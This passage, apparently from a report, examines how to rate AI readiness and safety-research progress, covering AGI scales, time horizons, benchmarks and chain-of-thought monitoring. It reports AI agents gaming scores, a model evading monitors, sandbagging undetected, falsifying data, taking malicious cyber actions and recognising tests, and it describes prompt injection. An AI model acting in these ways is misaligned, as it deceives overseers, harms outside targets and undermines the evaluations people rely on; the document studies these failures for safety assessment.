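Browne and Bailey (2025) argue in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that a military AI system can meet the ordinary readiness levels and still be unfit to use. A program that recognises targets might reach level 7 after a successful field trial and then fail in fog. Mechanical parts mostly fail in ways engineers can predict and repeat, but an AI system's failures depend on details of the situation that testers may not have thought to vary.

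So they add five gates, each with a minimum standard:

- **Alignment:** the system's aims and behaviour stay within its commanders' intent and the rules of engagement.
- **Justified confidence:** testing across many conditions, including hostile ones, supports the claim that the system works.
- **Governance:** somebody is accountable for the system, monitors it and can switch it off.
- **Data readiness:** the training and test data cover the conditions the system will meet. A drone that learned only from summer images isn't ready for winter.
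- **Human readiness:** operators know when to trust the system and when to overrule it.

The five gates catch problems that a single demonstration would miss. *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026), a study of AI readiness scales and a method for automating them, reports that a related paper by Browne and others applied the gates to commercial systems at level 9. Some fell as low as level 1. The drop is striking, but the researchers who found it had also designed the gates and chosen the case studies.

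Browne and Bailey acknowledge that some of the standards are soft. They accept that complete assurance of alignment is probably impossible, especially in an open-ended environment, and suggest a threshold such as extensive testing without a violation. It is hard to say how much passing such tests would prove, and some models can detect when they are being tested. They would also let commanders use a system that only partly meets one criterion if the need is urgent and everyone knows about the shortfall, in which case the criterion warns of a risk but no longer prevents the system's use.

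An assessor who borrows the framework should watch for double counting. Governance and human readiness are facts about an organisation, and she should rate institutions separately. If she also counts these facts towards the maturity of the technology, a well-run company's technology will look more mature than it is.

Browne and Bailey also say outright that their framework does not cover general AI. It is for narrow systems that do specific tasks under human supervision, so citing its five gates as a test for general AI goes beyond its stated scope.

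### Scales made for general AI

*Levels of AGI*, published in 2023 by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, sets out the best-known scale made for general AI. It rates a system on performance and generality. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult, "Expert" means the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. A chess program can be Superhuman but narrow. A general system is Competent if it reaches the level of the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. The paper placed the ChatGPT of its day one level lower, at Emerging.

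"Levels of AGI" doesn't fix the list of tasks, so two careful people could give the same model different levels. It also deliberately rates what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. NASA's technology readiness scale does nearly the reverse, since a system that has never left the laboratory can't get past level 4, however capable it is. A government that reads "Competent AGI" as "ready for use" has confused the two scales. Morris and colleagues try to prevent this by rating autonomy separately, on a scale that runs from a tool a person fully controls to an agent that acts by itself.

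*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts a system as AGI if it matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The paper's list of ten abilities comes from a leading theory of human intelligence. Each ability is worth 10 percent, and a score of 100 percent means AGI. In the latest version of the paper, GPT-4 (2023) scores 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) scores 57 percent. The paper has no scores for newer models.

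GPT-5's total combines very uneven scores. The model gets full marks for reading and writing and for mathematics, 7 out of 10 for reasoning about new problems, 4 for vision, and 0 for storing new long-term memories. Percentages can be added in a way that readiness levels can't, but weighting the abilities equally is still a choice. With equal weights, a system that could learn nothing new from one day to the next could score 90 percent. Such a system might be an excellent translator, but as an employee it would need the same corrections every day. GAO's rule of taking the lowest score instead of the sum would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a zero, which seems too harsh for most purposes but about right for some.

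Tests made for people may also not measure the same thing in machines. Psychologists can infer a person's broader ability from a sample of problems because people who are good at one of the relevant skills tend to be good at the others. Nobody has shown that the same is true of AI models, and GPT-5's profile suggests that it often isn't. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their score doesn't directly predict automation or the spread of AI through the economy.

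### Time horizons and their ceiling

METR, the nonprofit that examined Anthropic's research data, uses a measure closer to actual work. Its staff collect tasks, mostly in software, and record how long skilled people take on each. They then run AI models on the same tasks and fit a curve relating each model's chance of success to the time people take. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Because task length is measured in human working time, a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in ten minutes.

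METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, put the horizon at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019. In March METR corrected its values for recent models, lowering them by up to 20 percent and leaving Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours. In May METR gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and said that the current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

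The ceiling exists because the suite has few tasks that take people longer than a day or two. When a model succeeds at almost everything, there are almost no failures to fit a curve to, and its true horizon might be 16 hours or 60. METR can add longer tasks, but each one means paying a skilled person for days, and developers release stronger models in the meantime. The measure becomes uninformative when people most want it, because decisions about the strongest models depend on how far past the ceiling they are.

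Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for most jobs. METR publishes an 80 percent horizon as well, which can be much shorter than the 50 percent horizon. In late 2025, it first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a margin of error from under two hours to over twenty. Its 80 percent horizon was 27 minutes.

We can roughly estimate the length of task the model would complete 95 percent of the time. On METR's curve, each doubling of a task's length divides the odds of success by the same factor. Going from 27 minutes to 4 hours 49 minutes takes about 3.4 doublings, and the odds fall from 4 to 1 (80 percent) to even. Reaching odds of 19 to 1, or 95 percent, would therefore take about 7.3 halvings from the 50 percent point, which gives tasks of around two minutes. This estimate shouldn't carry much weight, because it extends the curve well beyond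 the part METR reports, and a few faulty tasks in the suite would be enough to lower the success rate on short ones. But the headline figure of nearly five hours clearly doesn't mean that anyone could leave the model alone with five hours' worth of work.

Whether the gap matters depends on the consequences of a failure. A programmer who gets a bad draft can throw it away and ask again, so a model that succeeds half the time on long tasks may still save her a lot of work. If nobody checks the results, even a model that succeeds 80 percent of the time will get one task in five wrong without anyone noticing.

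### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, gives the player small, unfamiliar games without instructions. The player has to discover both the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games, but the best frontier model scored about 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March 2026.

In September the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which differed because the foundation tested it with two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes information to a model, keeps track of what has happened and carries out the model's actions. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, which treats every company's model alike, and 99.9 percent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information the model has available during a long game.

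The foundation uses 62.7 percent to compare models, which seems right, because otherwise a company could raise its ranking by improving its software without changing its model. For a decision about release, though, the higher score may be more relevant, because customers will use the model with whatever software makes it work best, and so will anyone who wants to misuse it. An assessor should rate the model together with the harness it will have in use, and treat the same model with a different harness as a new system.

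The two scores also make the zero for memory in *A Definition of AGI* harder to interpret. Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether a system has each underlying ability, and are wary of tricks that make up for a missing one. A harness that manages a model's notes is arguably such a trick, but it may be good enough for an employer, who has no reason to care where the memory is stored.

ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. A perfect score on small games is strong evidence that a system can learn their rules, but weaker evidence that it can run a warehouse, where the rules change during the work and some of the people involved are dishonest.

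### A worked example: one model, two jobs

A software company might want to use a frontier model of late 2026 as a coding assistant. This use is easy to describe. Engineers would give the model tasks in the company's own code. The model would edit a copy, with no access to the live system, and an engineer would read every change before it is merged. An assessor could see the whole operating environment in a day at the office.

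She picks three critical technologies: the model, the harness that lets it edit files and run tests, and the sandbox, a computer that isolates the model from everything else.

The harness has done this work every day for a year, with somebody monitoring it, so it gets a 9. The model came out last month. Assistants of its kind have a long record, and frontier systems have done much larger programming jobs. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions one that moved a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. But that record comes from other models and projects. This model has passed thorough tests on the company's past tasks, and she gives it an 8. The sandbox is new, and only one team has tried it on real work, so it gets a 7.

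The system is at level 7 because of the sandbox, so the company would have to address that to get a higher rating. Even a model that disables a failing check once in every 2,000 tasks could reach level 9, if the requirements allow for it and the engineers catch most of the cases.

Now the company wants the same model to do any desk job, with nobody checking its results.

The lower levels can still be applied. The principles are known, the concept is clear, and there is plenty of proof that the critical functions work. METR's tasks and ARC-AGI-3 show models and harnesses working together in controlled settings, which is roughly level 4. Level 5 requires a relevant environment that simulates the most important and most stressful parts of the real one. Nobody can say which parts those are for "any desk job", though they would have to include a payroll office at the end of the tax year, a customer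 who is trying to cheat, and a colleague who says one thing in writing and means another. Level 7 requires the operational environment itself, and level 8 requires tests across its full range, which are impossible when that environment has no boundary.

People are general workers too, but employers can hire an accountant without testing her in every office because they know a great deal about how people fail. An accountant who can do the difficult parts of the job can almost always do the easy ones, and she usually notices when a task is beyond her ability. She also works for one firm at a time, whereas a flaw in a model is present in every copy, in thousands of firms at once.

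A better reply is to draw jobs at random from an official list of occupations and try the model in each. That would support a useful claim about what share of today's jobs the model can do. It still wouldn't make the upper levels usable, because general AI would change the environment in which the assessor tested it. Engineers can measure the radiation around Jupiter once and design for it, because it doesn't depend on how many probes NASA sends. But a model that negotiates well against human buyers will soon face buyers that are also models, and it may behave differently against them.

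Following earlier work for the European Commission, Vasquez and colleagues hold that a readiness rating means nothing until somebody fixes the technology's scope. Readiness tends to fall as generality rises, so a narrow version can be at the top of the scale while the general version is still basic research. Evidence from a narrow use can count toward a broad claim, but only at the level it supports for that claim, which is usually lower. By that rule, the coding assistant's record adds little to the general worker's rating. She should report level 4 for the general worker and say that levels 5 and above are undefined for the use as described. A 5 or 6 would wrongly suggest that more testing of a similar kind would eventually produce a 9.

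The company can use the upper levels again if it narrows the task to be rated. "Update outside software libraries overnight in our own code, and restore the old version if any test fails" is limited enough for an assessor to simulate, try and watch in use. A firm that worked through fifty such jobs would have fifty ratings and might reasonably call the result a general worker, but the fifty-first job would still need its own rating.

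Suppose the coding assistant does reach level 9. The company then has good reason to believe that the assistant will keep doing what its engineers need, in their office, under their rules. But the assessment didn't cover whether the company will stop hiring junior programmers, or whether anyone will understand the assistant's code in ten years, so level 9 is compatible with any answer to those questions. The range of possible effects is even wider for the field as a whole. Genewein and colleagues think general AI might radically change work, politics and science, or might turn out to be a "normal technology" with effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones. Both outcomes involve the same capability, so we can't use a rating of that capability to decide which to prepare for.

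CFC refrigerators would have earned a 9 in the 1930s, decades before anyone connected them with the ozone layer.

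## Rating the progress of safety research

A technology can work well and still do harm, so an assessor has to rate the progress of safety research separately. She could measure inputs, such as money and staff, or outputs, such as papers and scores on safety benchmarks. Or she could look for outcomes, meaning cases where a method prevented a failure in a model more capable than the ones researchers developed it on.

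Suppose a company hires fifty safety researchers, who publish thirty papers on stopping models from deceiving users, but its next model deceives users as often as the last one did. Inputs (researchers) and outputs (papers) have both increased, but the outcome for users has not improved. Only outcomes are direct evidence of readiness, because the decision is about the next model, which is usually stronger than any model in the papers.

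Inputs are also becoming harder to interpret, because AI now does some of the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) put the cost of running one automated researcher at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid people. Five automated researchers running for 48 hours would cost $960, excluding the computers they train models on, while one person costs $1,200 for eight hours. The amount of safety research a company does could therefore rise while its safety budget falls, or the reverse.

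Outcomes are the hardest evidence to obtain. Researchers can't test a method on a stronger model until someone has trained one, which is too late to inform the decision to train it. To be sure that the method caused any improvement, the company would also need a version of the model trained without it. And a model may behave well in a test only because it has recognised the test.

### Safetywashing

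People usually cite benchmark scores as evidence of progress because they lack outcomes to cite. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a paper by a team led from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, checked what those scores measured. The title means presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. For example, a company trains a larger model, which scores higher on a truthfulness test because it knows more facts, and the company announces that its models are becoming safer.

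To find out how often this could happen, Ren and colleagues first collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark to the same average and spread, so that none would dominate just because its scores varied more.

Then they used principal component analysis to reduce each model's dozen scores to one number. This technique finds the weights that make the weighted sum of the scores vary most across models, and each model's sum is its general capability score. In the chat models, this score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation across all the capability benchmarks, so models that were good at one kind of task tended to be good at the others.

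Finally, they ran the same models on safety benchmarks, reversed scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and calculated Spearman's correlation between each safety ranking and the capability ranking. The correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With no ties, it equals 1 − 6*S*/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of models and *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks.

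Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 on truthfulness. *S* is 2 and the correlation is 0.9, so the truthfulness test adds little information to the capability tests. If the same models rank 4, 2, 5, 1, 3 at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards), *S* is 26 and the correlation is −0.3.

The real benchmarks were about as varied as that:

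| Benchmark | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Used in research on supervising answers about long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups equally | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −0.31 |
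| Sycophancy | Not simply agreeing with the user | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology part | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA tracked capability at least as closely as an ordinary capability test does. Ren and colleagues concluded that this was true of around half of the safety benchmarks. The scoring formula could matter as much as the subject. On the same questions, two common ways to score whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy correlated with accuracy at 0.96 and 0.20.

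When the correlation is high, a rising score is poor evidence of progress in safety research, because a larger model would probably have scored higher anyway. The property can still be worth having, as truthfulness is. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since random scores would also produce one. The negative correlation for sycophancy may be the most useful result in the table, because it identifies a flaw that grew worse as models improved. Ren and colleagues advise researchers to work on flaws like this, which will persist in later models, rather than those that scale is likely to fix.

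The study's figures are out of date because its strongest models were Mixtral 8x22B and Llama 3 70B, which are far weaker than the models of 2026. The method has held up better, and others have since extended it.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see whether tests of the same thing ranked the models alike. Capability tests mostly did, but the correlation between two tests of refusal, of bias or of unsafe-content detection was often near zero or negative. That may be partly because "bias" covers several different faults. The scoring method also mattered, and whether another language model graded the answers was a better predictor of which benchmarks would agree than their subject was.

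BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, seems to measure reasoning more than bias. A typical question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that one can't tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. When companies release a model, BBQ is often the only bias result they report.

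An assessor also cannot rely on an overall safety score. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that three separate abilities explained the results much better than one. A model could therefore improve at refusing harmful requests without improving on the others.

A program can outscore some models on a safety benchmark without having the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of AI agents at work and judges whether each is safe. About 53 percent of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record and is right 53 percent of the time, which earns it 0.69 out of 1 on the benchmark's main measure. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all five could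 tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

Wang and colleagues also warn about small samples. Across seven models, they found a correlation of −0.64 between two kinds of safety, which suggested a trade-off, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. An assessor who receives a safety score should therefore ask how many models any claimed pattern is based on, how closely the score tracks capability, and what a program that always gave the same answer would score.

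### Automated alignment research

Chen and colleagues come closer to measuring outcomes. Their study, which Anthropic published in August 2026, tested whether AI agents could find ways to correct ten known failures in other models. The failures included sycophancy, deception, revealing private information and answering confidently without knowing. (In March, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, had reported an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak.)

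For each failure, five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. Each agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour and receive a score. It could also see what the other four had tried. The researchers did not allow the agents to copy behaviour from a stronger model or use test data, and they rejected methods that damaged the small model's general abilities.

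The score for each benchmark was the share of the remaining gap that the method closed. If a model was honest 60 percent of the time and training raised this to 90 percent, the method closed three quarters of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five benchmarks for each failure by taking their geometric mean, which stopped the agents from succeeding by fixing a single test. The geometric mean multiplies the shares together before taking a root, so a method that closes 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third scores zero, whereas its arithmetic mean would be 53 percent.

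On all ten failures, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark that the agents did not know about. The gains persisted when the researchers applied the selected methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. In longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every case.

For deception, Anthropic reported that the automated researchers closed 85 percent of the gap and human researchers closed 20 percent. The comparison favors the agents because the 28 people each had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not test it and try again. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and the highest of that many noisy scores usually includes some luck. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat the two results as directly comparable. They suggest that people choose the tests, agents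 search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

The larger models in these experiments were small compared with frontier models. One early trial came closer to the case that matters, in which a model helps align a stronger successor. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5 an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet on a general index. In about 60 hours, Sonnet produced roughly 2,400 training examples that raised the unfinished model's score on an automated alignment audit to 65 percent. The released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent.

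This is encouraging, but the audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet was trying to fix, and the unfinished model had already received some training relevant to alignment. Nobody tested whether the gains would last through the extensive further training that commercial models undergo. Anthropic was also assessing how well its own models do research.

Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result. But the agents didn't try very hard to avoid detection, and a more determined agent might be harder to catch.

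Even an honest agent could mislead its supervisors when its work is hard to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Irving et al., 2026) describes a research programme in which no agent sabotages anything, but the convincing results contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. The developers would then wrongly be confident that they had aligned the next model. A benchmark could show whether a fix for one of the ten failures had worked, but without a benchmark an agent has no score to improve. Automation will therefore probably speed up work on failures that people can already measure and do less for the rest, so the field's average could rise without progress on its worst problems.

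### Reasoning that monitors can read

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Companies use other models to monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. A monitor that sees only a model's actions may be unable to tell a deliberate failure from a mistake, but the reasoning can sometimes show which it was.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published with the model in September 2026, reported a substantial fall in how much a model's reasoning reveals. Astra's reasoning was less likely than that of earlier models to contain incriminating information. OpenAI tests this by showing monitors cases of model misbehavior and measuring the share they catch. Some monitors see only the reasoning, some only the actions, and some both. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded, and it could deliberately do badly on a test without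 its monitors noticing.

Most of this evidence comes from tests in which people instructed the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary text. But Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of the tasks it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold.

OpenAI nevertheless judged Astra better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It replayed 54,218 internal programming tasks with each model, using simulated tools. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's.

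The two findings can't be interpreted separately, because OpenAI's production monitors read the reasoning as well as the actions. If the monitor caught 90 percent of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 42 percent of Astra's, each model would have seriously misbehaved about 81 times. Such a large drop in the detection rate seems unlikely for acts like deleting data, which can be detected without reading the reasoning, as OpenAI points out. For subtler misbehaviour, the lower count is weaker evidence that Astra misbehaves less.

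People disagree about the cause. Astra reportedly uses a new architecture in which part of the reasoning is not expressed in ordinary language, and Fortune (2026) reported that this had alarmed safety researchers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues complained that the first press report had caused undue alarm, and said that the company had limited its use of the design. OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. The company is fairly confident that the architecture didn't cause this, but is still investigating what did. Until it knows why the safeguard weakened, it can't say whether the safeguard will weaken further in the next model.

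### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this ability, because test results are no longer valid if models behave differently in tests than in use.

The ability to recognize tests seems to be growing in the strongest models. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, examined Astra before its release. Astra's reasoning included a remark that it might be in a test in 41 percent of samples, compared with 28 percent for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 51 percent. These figures count only what a model writes down, so they may underestimate how often a model recognizes a test if its written reasoning has become less informative.

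In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo had only three days for its tests, and Astra recognised so many of them that Apollo did not regard the low rates as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

Bad behaviour is also hard to interpret when a model can recognise a test. The AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Everything was simulated, and Astra often considered that possibility in its reasoning. It may have attacked only because it had correctly concluded that nobody would get hurt. The institute doesn't know whether this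 is why, and notes that other companies' models have wrongly concluded that parts of a real environment were simulated.

A rating of the field should also consider what makes models able to recognize tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) tested how well open models could tell test conversations from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best open model scored 0.71, and people had scored 0.82. Making a model ten times larger added only about 0.07, while training it to follow instructions added between 0.05 and 0.17. Nobody has established that the same holds for frontier models, but if it does, developers might be able to limit test recognition by changing how they train models, which would give them more options than if size were the main cause.

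### A ladder for rating one problem

An assessor can use all this to rate progress by taking one safety problem at a time and identifying the highest level of evidence researchers have reached.

| Rung | What researchers have shown | How the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The problem is defined | Two people who read the definition agree on which examples show the failure | The definition covers only mild or familiar forms |
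| 2. A test exists | The test separates models with the failure from models without it | The score tracks capability, or rewards giving the same answer every time |
| 3. A method passes the test | The method also works on a test its developers didn't use, and does no harm elsewhere | The result is the luckiest of many attempts |
| 4. The result holds on a stronger model | The method works on a model stronger by a margin that researchers fixed in advance | The stronger model recognises the test |
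| 5. Outsiders reproduce it | A team with nothing to gain gets the same result with its own tests | The outsiders had too little time or access |

A field can publish a great deal without becoming more ready for general AI, because outputs can move a problem only as far as rung 3, and outcomes begin at rung 4.

Each rating applies to a problem and a particular model. Chen and colleagues' method for deception worked on a model 4.5 times the size of the original, but the original was tiny, so a company deciding whether to release a frontier model should count the method as rung 3. When a stronger model appears, every problem at rung 4 or 5 goes back to rung 3 until someone repeats the tests on that model. Like technology readiness levels, the rungs are in order but not necessarily equal steps apart, so nobody should average them across problems.

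### Three problems on the ladder

Research on prompt injection is among the more advanced. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in a web page or an email, and an AI agent that reads it follows them instead of its user's. The problem is clearly defined, and there are many tests for it. OpenAI has dropped two older tests because recent models nearly always pass them. The company trains its models against an automated attacker, and it did more of this training for Astra. On its main test of hidden instructions, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23 percent to 99.79 percent.

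Astra is stronger than the models on which OpenAI developed the method, so the problem is at rung 4. Gray Swan, a company that makes tools for attacking AI systems, also tested Astra in collaboration with OpenAI, which is a start on rung 5. The problem would fully reach that rung only if outsiders tried the training method on a model of their own.

Rung 4 doesn't mean the problem is solved. If each attack has a 0.21 percent chance of working, and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 500 attempts has about a 65 percent chance of at least one success. At the earlier rate, he was almost certain to succeed. That risk is probably acceptable for an agent that summarises news articles, but probably not for one that can move money. A developer has to defend that level of risk in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

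By contrast, progress on keeping a model's reasoning readable has reversed. According to Gizmodo, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers co-signed a paper in mid-2025 that described reading the chain of thought as valuable but "fragile". OpenAI has also said that such monitoring helped its researchers reduce misbehaviour in its models. This work had reached rung 3, because researchers had defined the problem, built tests for it and found a method that worked on the models of the time. The method fails rung 4 because it works less well on Astra. OpenAI is looking into alternatives, such as monitoring the activity inside a model instead of its text. Those need their own ratings, separate from the one given to reading the text.

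By this measure, work on scalable oversight has barely begun, although people have been studying it for years. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) defines it as the problem of aligning models that are smarter than people. The practical difficulty is supervising work when the supervisor can't tell whether it is right. A test would need tasks on which the supervisors can't recognise a good answer but the testers can.

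Researchers use stand-ins to study whether experts could supervise a system that surpasses them. One is GPQA, a set of science questions that skilled people outside the subject can't answer even by searching online, so non-experts can act as supervisors while experts mark the results. The design is sensible, but Ren and colleagues found that a model's GPQA score correlates with its general capability at 0.78. A rising score shows that models know more science, but it is little evidence that anyone can supervise them better. Even a good result with non-experts would leave open whether experts could supervise a system that surpasses all of them. The problem is at rung 1, or at rung 2 for anyone who accepts the stand-ins.

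### Rating safety before the systems exist

A critic might say that none of these ratings applies to general AI. The dangerous failures may appear only in systems that nobody has built, and a method that corrects today's models could fail on those systems without warning.

There is already some evidence for this view. After its models broke into three organisations during tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present", even though it had built the models and could examine them as much as it liked. Chen and colleagues add that some failures have no benchmark because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one, and that others may show up only when an agent works for days. Experiments on those slower failures would take far longer than the half-hour training runs that let their agents try so many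 ideas.

If general AI comes, it will come after a series of weaker models, and each new model lets researchers test whether the last generation's methods still work. Before a release, they can write down which methods they expect to keep working, then check. They can also track how some flaws grow. Sycophancy was getting worse with capability across the models of 2024, so anyone who looked at the trend had reason to expect it in later models.

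The reply holds for many problems, but it relies on a short record. A method with a 45 percent chance of failing on each new generation would still succeed five times in a row about one time in twenty. Five generations also count as five trials only if the next model resembles the earlier ones. With both readable reasoning and test recognition, a new model changed the conditions of the test, which made earlier successes less informative.

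That seems to allow a limited rating. An assessor can say that a method has reached rung 4 for the current model, and that this is some reason to expect it to work on the next model if developers build that model in much the same way. If they change the architecture or the training, she has less reason to expect this. She should give no rating for superintelligence, as she left the upper readiness levels undefined for a model that can do any desk job.

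Failures that have never occurred remain the hardest to anticipate. Anthropic has since added tests aimed at the behaviour it missed, including a hacking exercise that has no legitimate solution. These tests will help it catch the same failure in its next model, but not a new kind of failure. Chen and colleagues propose training a model to forecast failures by having it predict what went wrong in each past generation of models from what developers knew about the one before. Nobody has yet shown that this works, but it could be tested now because developers already know which failures the later generations had.

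## Rating the preparedness of companies and governments

When a safety method stops working on a new model, somebody has to notice, decide what to do and have the power to do it. Most preparedness ratings rely on documents, because outsiders can read a company's safety policy or a country's AI strategy but can rarely watch the company or government handle an emergency. These ratings are useful only if institutions with good documents also perform well, which is sometimes not the case.

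### Nine companies, graded

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a widely reported rating of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the Statement on Superintelligence. The July edition rates nine companies on 37 indicators, such as whether outsiders test a model before its release. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

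The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a survey to fill the gaps. Seven outside reviewers, a mix of AI researchers and governance specialists, then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew, using a written standard instead of ranking the companies against each other. On existential safety, which covers preparation for systems that match or exceed people, a B requires plans "likely to prevent catastrophic risks" and an F means no credible strategy. Each reviewer chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain grades.

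| Company | Overall score (A+ is 4.3) | Overall grade | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

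These grades come from the table in the full report. The text around it is less careful. In one place it gives OpenAI a C+ overall, but the table gives a C. It also states that no company "exceeds C-" on existential safety, although the highest grade in the table is a D+. The first slip is easy to understand, because OpenAI scored 2.28, a C+ is worth 2.3, and the institute appears to round down. Anthropic, at 2.66, just missed a B-. These differences are too small to support an argument.

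Existential safety is the domain most relevant to general AI, and it has the lowest grades. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did better than the other six companies mainly because they had a record of research on the subject and supported outside researchers. The reviewers found no explicit safety strategy at any of the three, so a D+ is largely credit for these inputs and outputs. Anthropic's overall C+ obscures this weakness because its other five domains average about 2.9, or B−.

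### What expert grades can show

The institute wants a ban on developing superintelligence, and Axios points out that several of its reviewers share its worries about advanced AI. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing also reward companies for cooperating with the institute, one for answering the survey and the other for endorsing its Statement on Superintelligence. Z.ai answered the survey and was the only company whose chief executive had signed the statement. It still got a D for information sharing, so these two indicators can't have counted for much.

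The panel's views probably lower every company's grade for existential safety. They may also affect the ranking, because companies score higher on another indicator if their leaders speak publicly about catastrophic risk. The chief executive of Mistral calls such warnings "distraction tactics", and if he were right, his company would be losing marks because of a sound judgement.

Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models for anyone to download and adapt. This is only partly convincing, because Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also publish models and scored higher. Mistral also hasn't written a safety framework, which a company can do even if it publishes its models.

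The last column of the table shows a more serious problem. The five companies that answered the survey have the five highest scores. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may raise a company's score by giving the reviewers something to credit. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor disclosure from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. In this edition, xAI sent no answers for the first time since the original edition, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. Some of that fall may be due to its silence.

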